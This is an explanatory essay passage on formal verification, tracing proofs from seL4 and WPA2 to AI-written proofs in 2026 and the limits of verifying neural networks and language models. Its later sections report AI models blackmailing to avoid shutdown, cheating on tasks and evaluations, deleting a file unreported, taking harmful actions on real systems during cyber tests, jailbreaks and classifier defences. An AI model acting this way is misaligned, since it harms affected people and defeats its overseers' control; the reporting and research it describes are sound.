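Vardi thinks this difficulty explains why chip companies took up model checking in the 1990s. Model checking covers chosen properties, not complete correctness, but it takes much less effort than a full proof because a computer does most of the checking. Intel later went further and dropped its usual coverage-driven testing altogether for the part of a processor that carries out its instructions. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola et al., 2009) describes some twenty person-years of verification on that part.

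The US military's research agency, DARPA, wanted to know whether proof would stop a determined attacker. Its HACMS programme, which Fisher, Launchbury and Richards describe in *The HACMS program* (2017), began with a small drone that a team of professional hackers could take over. Researchers rebuilt its software with safer programming languages and proofs about critical parts. They later put seL4 on an unmanned Boeing helicopter and gave the hackers control of one compartment of its computer. The hackers couldn't break out or disturb the flight. This is a test result, and a different team might have done better. But Hoare's mosquito argument leaves out attackers like these, and the proved boundary held against them even though much of the software inside it had no proof.

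### Where the proofs stopped

Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems whose developers had proved them correct. Each system was designed to keep several computers in agreement even if messages between them were lost. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the users. For example, one proof assumed that no message would arrive twice, but the software used a method of sending messages that sometimes delivers duplicates. Three bugs were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. One of those tools could report that a program had passed when the prover had crashed.

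Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the proved protocols, which are the rules for reaching agreement and the hardest part to get right. The proofs had worked, and testers could also use them to decide where to look for bugs. The team built a testing tool aimed at the proofs' boundaries and assumptions, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

An attack on Wi-Fi in the same year exposed a similar gap in a specification. Researchers had proved years earlier that WPA2, the standard protection for wireless networks, kept its encryption key secret. Without learning the key, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens tricked devices into installing it twice, which restarted a counter whose values must never repeat and let them decrypt messages. The earlier proof was correct, but its model left out the installation of keys.

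Hardware can also undermine a proof. In the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, published in 2018, a program works out secrets from traces that a processor leaves when it executes instructions early to save time. The official description of the processor's instructions doesn't cover those traces, so a proof based on it can't rule out the attacks. Vardi considers the gap between the description and the actual circuits a major barrier to full verification.

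### What the successes had in common

In each success, the part that people proved was small compared with everything that depended on it, mostly by design. The engineers on Line 14 separated the braking limits from the rest of the driving, and the seL4 team kept as much as it could out of the kernel. *The Ethics of Safety-Critical Systems* recommends the same separation for safety-critical software in general, so that developers can focus their effort where it matters. It also warns them never to treat proof as an alternative to testing.

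The purpose of the software was also stable. Trains will always have to stop before they hit something, and the rules of division won't change. A proof that takes years is worthwhile if a hundred metro lines can share it, but not if the specification changes every week, as De Millo and colleagues said of ordinary business software. Software can also fail when it stays the same but its surroundings change. The Ariane 5 rocket failed on its first flight in 1996 while running code that had always worked on an earlier rocket. The Therac-25 shared code with a machine whose interlocks had kept the code's errors from doing much harm.

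Finally, people could say precisely what counted as correct, such as the right quotient for a division or a train's ability to stop in the distance available. But precision alone did not make proof worthwhile. Lecomte and colleagues tried to carry a proof from the specification of a smartcard chip down to its circuit design, and the resulting chip passed its product tests. However, they needed their best people to describe the chip at dozens of levels of detail, and nobody adopted the method. Hoare accepts that engineers will often decide a precise specification isn't worth its cost and rely on testing instead.

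## What changes when AI writes the proofs

For decades, software proofs were rare because they were expensive. Verifying the small seL4 kernel took 20 person-years, and Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. In December 2025 he argued that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs needed to remove them, and that users bear much of the cost of bugs. He predicted that AI would soon make proofs vastly cheaper. Ten months later, AI had written about 900 times as many lines of proof for one project as the seL4 team wrote for its kernel.

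### 123 libraries in a few weeks

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, collections of ready-made code that other programs use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, collaborated on the project with Theorem, a verification startup.

The specifications came from tests that already existed. All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Each test passes its inputs to the library through one entry point. The work went roughly like this:

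1. Take an existing test, and require the right outcome for every possible input under 64 megabytes instead of a random sample.
2. State this as a property of the compiled program, the actual instructions for a type of processor called RISC-V. The proof then doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.
3. Have Claude write a proof in Rocq, a language for formal proofs.
4. Have Rocq's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, accept or reject it.
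5. Where a bug gets in the way, have Claude correct the code.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports a guarantee that, for each of these entry points, the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (an assertion is a check in the code for something that should always be true). Fuzzing could never establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

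The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing, which tests software on random inputs, had missed, some of them for years, and prepared fixes. One bug was a memory overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

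Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. Even if all fifteen people named on the announcement had worked full-time for two months, the total would be two and a half person-years, an eighth of what seL4 took. This estimate excludes computing and any earlier work on tools. The seL4 team also proved that its kernel meets a full specification, whereas most of the new proofs show only that a program doesn't crash. A library for unpacking files could meet that standard even if it always returned an empty file. In one case, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression program, follows the published standard.

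The guarantee also has limits, which Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge. They modelled each program as a single file that does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux. The proofs don't cover the copies of these libraries on most people's computers, which run on x86 or ARM processors with different compiled instructions and a different standard library. Corrections to the source code should still help on any processor. Claude also could not prove some entry points safe, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those.

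### Closer to the computers people use

Other teams soon began to close that gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering a complete run of a program on an x86 processor with glibc, the standard library on most Linux machines. This is much harder than a proof for RISC-V. The version of one glibc text-comparison routine that Leip's team had to handle has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the equivalent in the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used has 14 instructions and four jumps. The team used AI models with expert guidance, starting in mid-September and publishing at the end of October. Its proof still assumes one specific processor, and the team describes the release as a research preview.

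Google DeepMind proved something much more ambitious about Signal, the encrypted messaging service. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), the company's announcement, gives the length of the proof as over three million lines. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), the technical report, gives it as about 6.5 million. A person and an AI agent wrote the specifications together in Lean, another language for formal proofs. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted only proofs that Lean's kernel had checked against the specification people had approved.

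The agents proved several security properties of Signal's unmodified code, compiled for the ARM processors found in phones. For example, somebody who steals a user's keys today can't read yesterday's messages, and a conversation can become secure again after a theft. Researchers had often proved such properties about protocols on paper, but that wasn't enough to protect Wi-Fi. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe theirs as the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. However, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library.

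### Trusting a proof that nobody can read

Reading 180 million lines at one line a second, without a break, would take more than five years. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that a proof nobody reads could never convince anyone. But a formal proof is a long list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by one of a few rules. For example, one rule allows you to conclude Q from "P" and "if P, then Q". The kernel only has to recognise these rules. If an AI invents a step that no rule permits, the kernel rejects the proof and the AI has to try again. Kleppmann considers proofs one of the best uses for language models because invented steps waste time but do no harm.

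The kernel establishes that a statement follows from certain assumptions, but people still have to check the assumptions and the statement. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and fills 13 million lines, is an example. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a separate program confirmed that its final statement matches the one in Lean's main library of mathematics. After these checks, nobody has to read the 29,500 intermediate theorems to know that the result is true. When Andrew Wiles presented the first human proof in 1993, mathematicians needed two months of intensive checking to find a serious gap.

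For the Fermat proof, the agents wrote about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At $25 per million tokens, a price assumed here for illustration, that would cost $150,000, not counting the text the agents read. This is a lot for one theorem, but mathematicians had expected the job to take years.

Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line, whereas the trusted specifications and processor description for Signal fill about 26,000. That is only one line for every 250 lines of proof, but an expert would still need a long time to read them, and any mistake in them could make the proof worthless. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) considers the trusted base of such projects huge because it includes models of both the processor and the operating system.

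The kernel may contain mistakes too. Keles notes that when someone announces a new Lean proof, people now ask whether the AI could have exploited an error in the kernel. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, recommends cross-checking proofs with several independently written kernels. He also thinks the AI and the verification should come from different suppliers. Anthropic didn't write Rocq's kernel, but Anthropic and Theorem chose the specifications and the machine model. Anthropic is publishing previously unreleased trusted parts of the work and has invited others to check them, which is a reasonable response if others do check them.

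### The overflow under a proved program

An earlier experiment with zlib shows how the trusted base can fail. De Moura describes how his colleague Kim Morrison had Claude, with little human help, rewrite zlib in Lean, run the existing tests on the new version, and prove things about it. The main theorem is that, for any data under one gigabyte and at every compression level,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

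The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a later test of the program by another Claude agent, which was given the code without the theorems or documentation so that it wouldn't give up once it learned the program had been proved correct. The agent set up 16 fuzzers, which ran the program more than 105 million times in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the Lean application code but found one in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

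To store n bytes of data, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. The test involved a ZIP file of only 156 bytes that gave the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the computer can hold in one piece. The sum is

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which is too large to hold, so it wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and tried to read a vastly larger amount of data into them. This is the same kind of error as in the Therac-25. It affected every version of Lean released up to that point.

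The fuzzers also crashed the part of the program that opens ZIP archives. That part used the size stated in the file without checking it and ran out of memory. Claude had proved nothing about this code. As with CompCert and the three systems that Fonseca and colleagues tested, the errors were outside what the proofs covered.

The main theorem is also weaker than it looks. A program that left all data unchanged would satisfy it, so ordinary tests were needed to show that the new version produces files in the zlib format. The theorem also covers only files that the new version itself produced, and an attacker can send a file that no legitimate program would produce.

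Proofs about compiled programs deal with part of this problem, since the compiled file includes the runtime's instructions. Anyone trying to prove that the ZIP program never crashed would have got stuck at the faulty addition. This is a strong argument for working with compiled programs, as all the autumn projects did, even though it makes the proofs much longer.

### Is the specification now the hard part?

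Kleppmann expects formal verification to become mainstream, and thinks the obstacle may soon be culture rather than technology. De Moura expects it to spread to almost any project where bugs are expensive. Both say the hard part will become writing the specification, but neither sees this as a serious barrier. Kleppmann considers writing a specification vastly easier than writing a proof. De Moura suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification for a fast one. For a route planner, this could be a program that tries every route and picks the shortest. An AI would then write the fast version and prove that the two always agree.

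*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that at the speed AI works, verification stops being a burden and becomes essential to getting anything done. It describes the work of one formal methods specialist and does not claim that others would have the same experience.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, worry more about what the proofs will be about. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress how much expertise it needs, but they cite measurements by others. In one test, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude essentially reproduced a model from a well-known academic paper. The model passed every check but had little to do with how Etcd works. Across leading AI systems, formal models scored close to 100% for correct syntax and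 about 46% for agreement with the code.

An AI can also get the statement wrong. In another test, researchers asked AI systems to translate the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. One system added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A proof checker would correctly accept the proof. In a third study, Lean could process 89.5% of the graduate-level statements an AI agent produced, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

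Tolmach and Klaus add that an AI rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is meant to prove instead of finding the bug. Google DeepMind's rule that people approve the specification first is a sensible precaution, but it works only if they understand what they are approving.

Keles is optimistic about formal verification overall, but he worries about how much software is now called "formally verified." When a proof took years, specialists staked their reputations on it and others examined it closely, so the label usually meant that somebody had proved something worthwhile. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of software carrying the label perhaps a thousandfold, and he wants people to name the properties they have verified instead. He also compares software to a car. A database has a precise job, like an engine, but there is no formula for the part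 that users see, just as there is none for a car seat.

The successes of 2026 are strong evidence that proofs have become easy to produce, but much weaker evidence that specifications have. Most of the statements about the 123 libraries came from fuzz tests, zlib has a published standard, and cryptographers had worked out what secure messaging requires long before any AI attempted the proofs. Much other software has no comparable source for a specification. In the French railway payroll example from De Millo and colleagues, an AI could now redo the proof whenever a rate changed, but somebody would still have to specify what each employee should earn.

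Making proofs easier to write helps most against attackers, who look for obscure memory errors like the one Claude found in libexpat. It would help less with accidents like those of the 737 MAX, where the requirements were wrong, though it could still help a little because people have to spell out their assumptions when they try to prove something. Tolmach and Klaus describe an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalise one of the company's own products and got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short requests. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but they don't think it establishes whether the code is correct.

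### Verified code from an unverified AI

Claude wrote proofs about 123 libraries. Nobody has proved anything comparable about Claude, but this doesn't weaken the library proofs, because people can rely on a proof without trusting its author. That idea is probably the part of Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that has held up best.

In a language model's ordinary work, such as advising a patient or negotiating a contract, there is no theorem to check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* explains that classical formal methods fit such models poorly because the models work in natural language and their outputs are partly random. Verifying the software that runs a model doesn't solve this problem. Engineers might prove that the software carries out every multiplication correctly and never crashes, but the model could still give correct instructions for making a weapon.

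When ARIA moved from guarantees about AI in the physical world to guarantees about code, it therefore moved towards the problem that AI makes easier. Guarantees about code still matter for controlling AI, because a capable system could escape its compartment through the same overlooked bugs that a human attacker could use. In DARPA's helicopter test, seL4 kept professional hackers inside their compartment. But an AI agent in a perfectly sealed compartment can still do harm with whatever its owner has allowed it to use, such as an email account or a company credit card.

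## What can be specified and proved about a language model

Anyone who lets an AI agent use their email account and credit card depends on how the model itself behaves. The leading developers describe the behaviour they want in long public documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company rewrote in January 2026.

### Rules for a character

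The Model Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of a developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. It also gives examples of good and bad answers. Anthropic's constitution absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Most of the document explains what Anthropic values and why, in the hope that Claude will cope with situations that no rule covers. This is close to Byrnes's guess that a specification for AGI would have to describe the AGI's disposition.

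Both documents partly provide the "damn specification" that Achiam wanted. The specification for the train doors referred to sensor readings, so anyone could check whether an action complied. The behaviour documents include instructions such as to be honest, or to weigh the benefits of a request against its risks, and two careful readers can disagree about whether an answer complied. Neither document sets a tolerable failure rate, such as aviation's one per billion flight hours.

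An AI developer trains the model on these documents, or on examples and ratings based on them. An aircraft manufacturer traces each requirement to the code that implements it, but nobody can identify the numbers in a model that implement a given paragraph. The only way to find out how well the model follows that paragraph is to observe the model's behavior.

### Teaching the reasons

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. They counted how often the model took a harmful action in tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

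| Extra training | Harmful actions in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same material | About 1% |
| A much smaller set in which Claude advises users about their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The result in the second row is surprising because every example showed the right behaviour in a situation very similar to the test. Examples of good reasons worked much better. The advice in the last row was far less similar to the test, but it needed only 1/28 as much text as the row above it.

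The advice also improved the model's results on a broader audit. Training on imitations of the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider it risky, since it lowers the score that would have revealed a problem but leaves most of the problem in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This training has the same weakness as fly-fix-fly, and it also makes the test less reliable.

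Kutasov and colleagues blame the original failures mostly on a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, but in the test the model acted on its own with software tools. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in a similar way, running code that had worked on the Ariane 4. Some of the other influences would be hard for any engineer to anticipate, such as Sonnet 4 behaving much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

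Later Claude models scored 0% on these tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee safety in all situations. They also can't fully explain why their methods work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic about alignment training at Anthropic generally, writing that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since some training carries over to new situations but developers can't yet predict which training will.

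### From 0.8% to 62.8%

Gray Swan, an outside startup that tests AI systems, has measured a simpler kind of disobedience. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by fooling the scoring program without doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free some space on a shared system. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan ran 25 such scenarios, repeating each version five times.

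| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The spread suggests that developers can do a great deal about cheating. But even with a 0.8% risk per task, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks, if the risk were independent for each task.

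Firmer instructions can reduce cheating without eliminating it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity exercises with and without instructions not to cheat. A detailed list of forbidden behaviour, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, the instructions increased cheating in four of the models.

Cheating also distorts tests of what models can do. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, the five models in the study each tried to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of their 475 runs, and didn't always admit it when asked.

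All of these rates can change with the setting in which a model works. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. A company that runs agents in teams therefore can't rely on a rate measured on agents working alone.

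### Told there was no internet

Tests of AI systems rest on assumptions about the test environment, and in 2026 one of these proved false. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions for each exercise stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. An outside company had built the exercises. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

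Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. The testers were in a similar position to the driver of the Essex train, who had a signal that all the doors were shut. Verified software for the compartment might not have helped, because it can correctly enforce a configuration that lets traffic out.

The train's door circuit had no evidence about the loose door, but the models had a good deal of evidence that the internet was real. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave a first account of three of the cases. Anthropic thought they were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that reading in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with increasingly clear signs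 that the internet was real. The model carried on until the evidence was unambiguous, and Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task.

The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but inferred that it was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The model stopped when it noticed the mistake, but this may have been luck, because it continued in most reruns.

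These cases fit Leveson's account of accidents, in which a controller acts on a wrong model of the world. Her remedy would be to ask beforehand what happens if the isolation fails. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests did not cover this question. None of them combined mixed evidence about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. In a later reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how much these results show, because the reconstruction really was a simulation.

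Better isolation would not have been enough in every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these cases from one that Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August, in which the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorised actions.

### Two neurons and a heater

All of this evidence comes from watching models run. Researchers can also prove properties of a trained neural network, and the basic method is simple enough to do by hand.

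Suppose that a very small network controls the heater of a tank. Its input x is how many degrees the tank is below the desired temperature, from 0 to 2. Its output y is how many degrees of heating it requests. Between them are two *neurons*, each of which does a small sum and replaces any negative result with zero:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

y = a − b.

The engineers want to prove that the network never requests more than 1.5 °C. Testers might try x = 0, 0.5 and 2 and get 0, 0.5 and 1. These outputs are all below 1.5, but infinitely many inputs remain untested. A verifier works with the whole range at once. If x lies between 0 and 2, then a lies between 0 and 2, and b lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2 − 0 = 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation combines the largest a with the smallest b, and no single x produces both. Omohundro's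 program overestimated x − x for the same reason.

The verifier can do better by splitting the range where the second neuron switches on:

| Input x | a | b | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | x | 0 | x, which is at most 1 |
| 1 to 2 | x | x − 1 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |

Within each row the network is ordinary algebra, and the output never exceeds 1. That proves the property for every input in the range.

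Each neuron can be on or off, so a network with 300 neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical verifiers avoid checking most of them. Many neurons stay on or stay off throughout a small region of inputs, and a verifier considers both cases separately only for neurons that make its bound on the output too loose. The proof also relies on assumptions it doesn't check. For example, it treats numbers as exact, but computers round them. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to make networks fail on inputs that verifiers had declared safe.

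### From collision warnings to photographs

The best-known early success was with ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Its table of advice took up more than two gigabytes, so engineers trained 45 small networks, with 300 neurons each, to give nearly the same advice in less than three megabytes. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to prove properties of these networks. For example, they proved that most of the networks would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed. They also found a case in which one network violated a required property.

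Since 2020, an annual competition called VNN-COMP has set problems for verification tools. One of the largest networks in the competition is VGG16, which recognises objects in photographs and has 138 million adjustable numbers. The task is to prove that slightly altering one or more pixels of a particular photograph can't change the network's answer, and the tools have managed this for some photographs. Each proof covers only one photograph and its near-copies, whereas the proof about the train doors covered every state the train could be in. Success with a network of this size therefore doesn't show that the tools are within a factor of ten or a hundred of handling a language model.

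Properties that cover a whole range of operation usually concern much smaller networks with a few measurable inputs. In one set of problems from the aerospace company Collins, a network estimates how much longer a bearing will last. Engineers want to know, among other things, that the estimate doesn't rise when the signs of wear get worse.

### What people have proved about transformers

Language models use a type of network called a *transformer*, which is harder to verify than VGG16. A transformer repeatedly calculates how much each word should affect the others. This involves multiplying uncertain quantities, so the bounds widen quickly. The vision transformers that VNN-COMP added in 2023 had fewer than 100,000 adjustable numbers.

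In 2020 Zhouxing Shi and colleagues computed how far the numerical representations of one or two words in a sentence could shift before a small transformer might change its classification of a review as favourable or unfavourable. A year later Gregory Bonaert and colleagues proved for some sentences that replacing any of the words with synonyms would leave the classification unchanged. This property is easy to specify because there are only two possible classifications, and swapping synonyms shouldn't change which one is correct. It is harder to specify what a chatbot should do, since it can give astronomically many answers and often several are good.

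In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues tried to prove how accurate a transformer is across all its possible inputs. They trained 151 tiny transformers, most of them to pick the largest of four numbers. With 64 possible values for each number, there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs, so a computer can establish the accuracy by trying them all. That is impossible for a chatbot, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different messages of just twenty tokens. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for shorter proofs, based on an understanding of how the network finds the largest number. These proofs guaranteed a lower accuracy than the networks actually had. Much of the gap came from small irregularities in the networks that nobody could explain, so the proofs had to cover the worst case, in which their effects all add up.

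Some theorems also apply to transformers in general. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass, though letting it write out intermediate steps relaxes the limit. This is an example of the "provably impossible" that Tegmark and Omohundro rely on, but knowing that a model can't evaluate certain long formulas in one pass does little to show that it is safe.

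In 2023 Yotam Wolf and colleagues treated a language model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved parts. They proved that if the bad part has any weight and is distinct enough from the rest, a long enough prompt can bring out the bad behaviour. Real models may not satisfy these assumptions, but if they do, an attacker can still elicit bad behaviour that training has made rare but not removed.

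### Why "no harmful answer" is not a theorem

A verifier needs a region of inputs, a set of forbidden outputs and a network small enough to analyse. All three are missing when the claim to be proved is "the model never gives a harmful answer".

The first difficulty is defining the region of inputs that a proof should cover. Photographs vary smoothly, so allowing each pixel to change by up to 1% gives a sensible region. Small changes to a sentence can matter much more, since adding "not" can reverse a request. Marco Casadio and colleagues studied small networks that read a numerical summary of a message, including one that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. They could prove that the network's classification stayed the same throughout a region around a known question. But such regions often contained few of the other ways people ask it, so a proof can be correct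 and still cover almost nothing that people write.

The forbidden outputs are even harder to specify. For the heater they were y > 1.5, but nobody has a formula for harmful text, and whether text does harm depends partly on who reads it and what they already know. Somebody could also ask for a dangerous procedure in ten pieces, each of which appears in school textbooks. A developer might define "harmful" as whatever a classifier rejects, but the theorem would then show only that the model never produces text the classifier rejects, and the classifier makes mistakes.

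Requiring that a language model never produce harmful text is also too strong. The model gives every token some probability of coming next, however small, so if the software samples from all of them, every possible text has some chance of appearing. A more useful requirement is a limit on the total probability of harmful texts. Suppose, for illustration, that ten billion harmful texts each had one chance in 10¹⁵ of appearing in a conversation. One of them would then appear in about one conversation in 100,000, or 1,000 times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Software can make many texts impossible by excluding the least likely tokens, but someone would still have to show that these include the harmful texts.

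Even with the first two problems solved, the model's size would still be an obstacle to proof. Generating a 500-token answer takes 500 passes through a network with billions of parameters, and each pass depends on the tokens chosen before it. Faster computers and AI-written proofs may help with this, but they won't supply a definition of harm.

### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation regulators had to deal with trained components before anyone proposed using language models in cockpits. The evidence they usually rely on for software works poorly for these components. The code that runs a neural network is mostly a short loop of multiplications, so a single test can run nearly every line without showing anything about the millions of numbers being multiplied. Tracing requirements to code also fails, for the same reason it fails with a behaviour document.

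The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a substitute called *learning assurance*. The developer first defines the conditions in which the component will operate. For a camera that finds runways, these would include the light, the weather, the angle of approach and the kinds of runway. The developer must then show that the training and test data represent those conditions, that the trained network performs well enough on data it hasn't seen, that small disturbances don't greatly change its output, and that the version in the aircraft behaves like the one in the laboratory. Formal proof can supply some of the evidence about disturbances. EASA and Collins examined this use in 2023, with the bearing network as their example.

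EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It leaves for later reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first detailed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been writing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Its drafts are narrower and cover components that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning.

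The FAA's 2024 roadmap also distinguishes between a system that has finished learning and one that keeps learning in service. The FAA thinks its existing methods can be adapted to the first kind, since each version stays fixed and can be assessed before use. It wants to start with applications where a mistake would do little harm and extend the methods as experience accumulates. It also warns against treating AI like a person, because the people who design and operate the system must remain responsible for it.

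A language model fits this scheme badly. Its developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning and replace it often, and its operating conditions are whatever anyone types. An airline could narrow those conditions by using a model only to summarise maintenance reports, much as the hospital did with its discharge notes. But few developers disclose what they trained on, so the airline would still have no good way to show that the training data represented those conditions.

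Another standard, ASTM F3269, instead uses a monitor and a trusted backup to bound the behavior of functions that are too complex to verify, which could include a neural network. Dalrymple's gatekeeper uses the same approach.

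## What filters and guards around a language model can assure

Nobody can yet prove that a language model will never give a harmful answer, but developers can check its inputs and outputs. People use the word "filter" for two very different checks: trained classifiers, which label text based on the examples they learned from, and guards, which enforce a precise rule.

### Classifiers with a constitution

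Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 were two AI models that screened conversations with Claude, one checking the user's messages and the other checking the answers. They were trained on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language for what to allow and what to block. This constitution was separate from the one that describes Claude's character. For example, its rules allowed college chemistry homework but not making the chemicals that the chemical weapons treaty restricts most tightly.

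The developers tested the classifiers with 10,000 artificial *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. *Exstill* (2026) reports that 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers also raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the original paper, estimated the extra computation from the amount of text each classifier had to read and write. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that outsiders paid to break the system found one *universal jailbreak*, a strategy that works on most of the test questions in a dangerous field.

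*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which checks each answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless on its own. It also saves money by working in two stages. A *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes as it writes, screens all traffic. About 5.5% then goes to a more expensive classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

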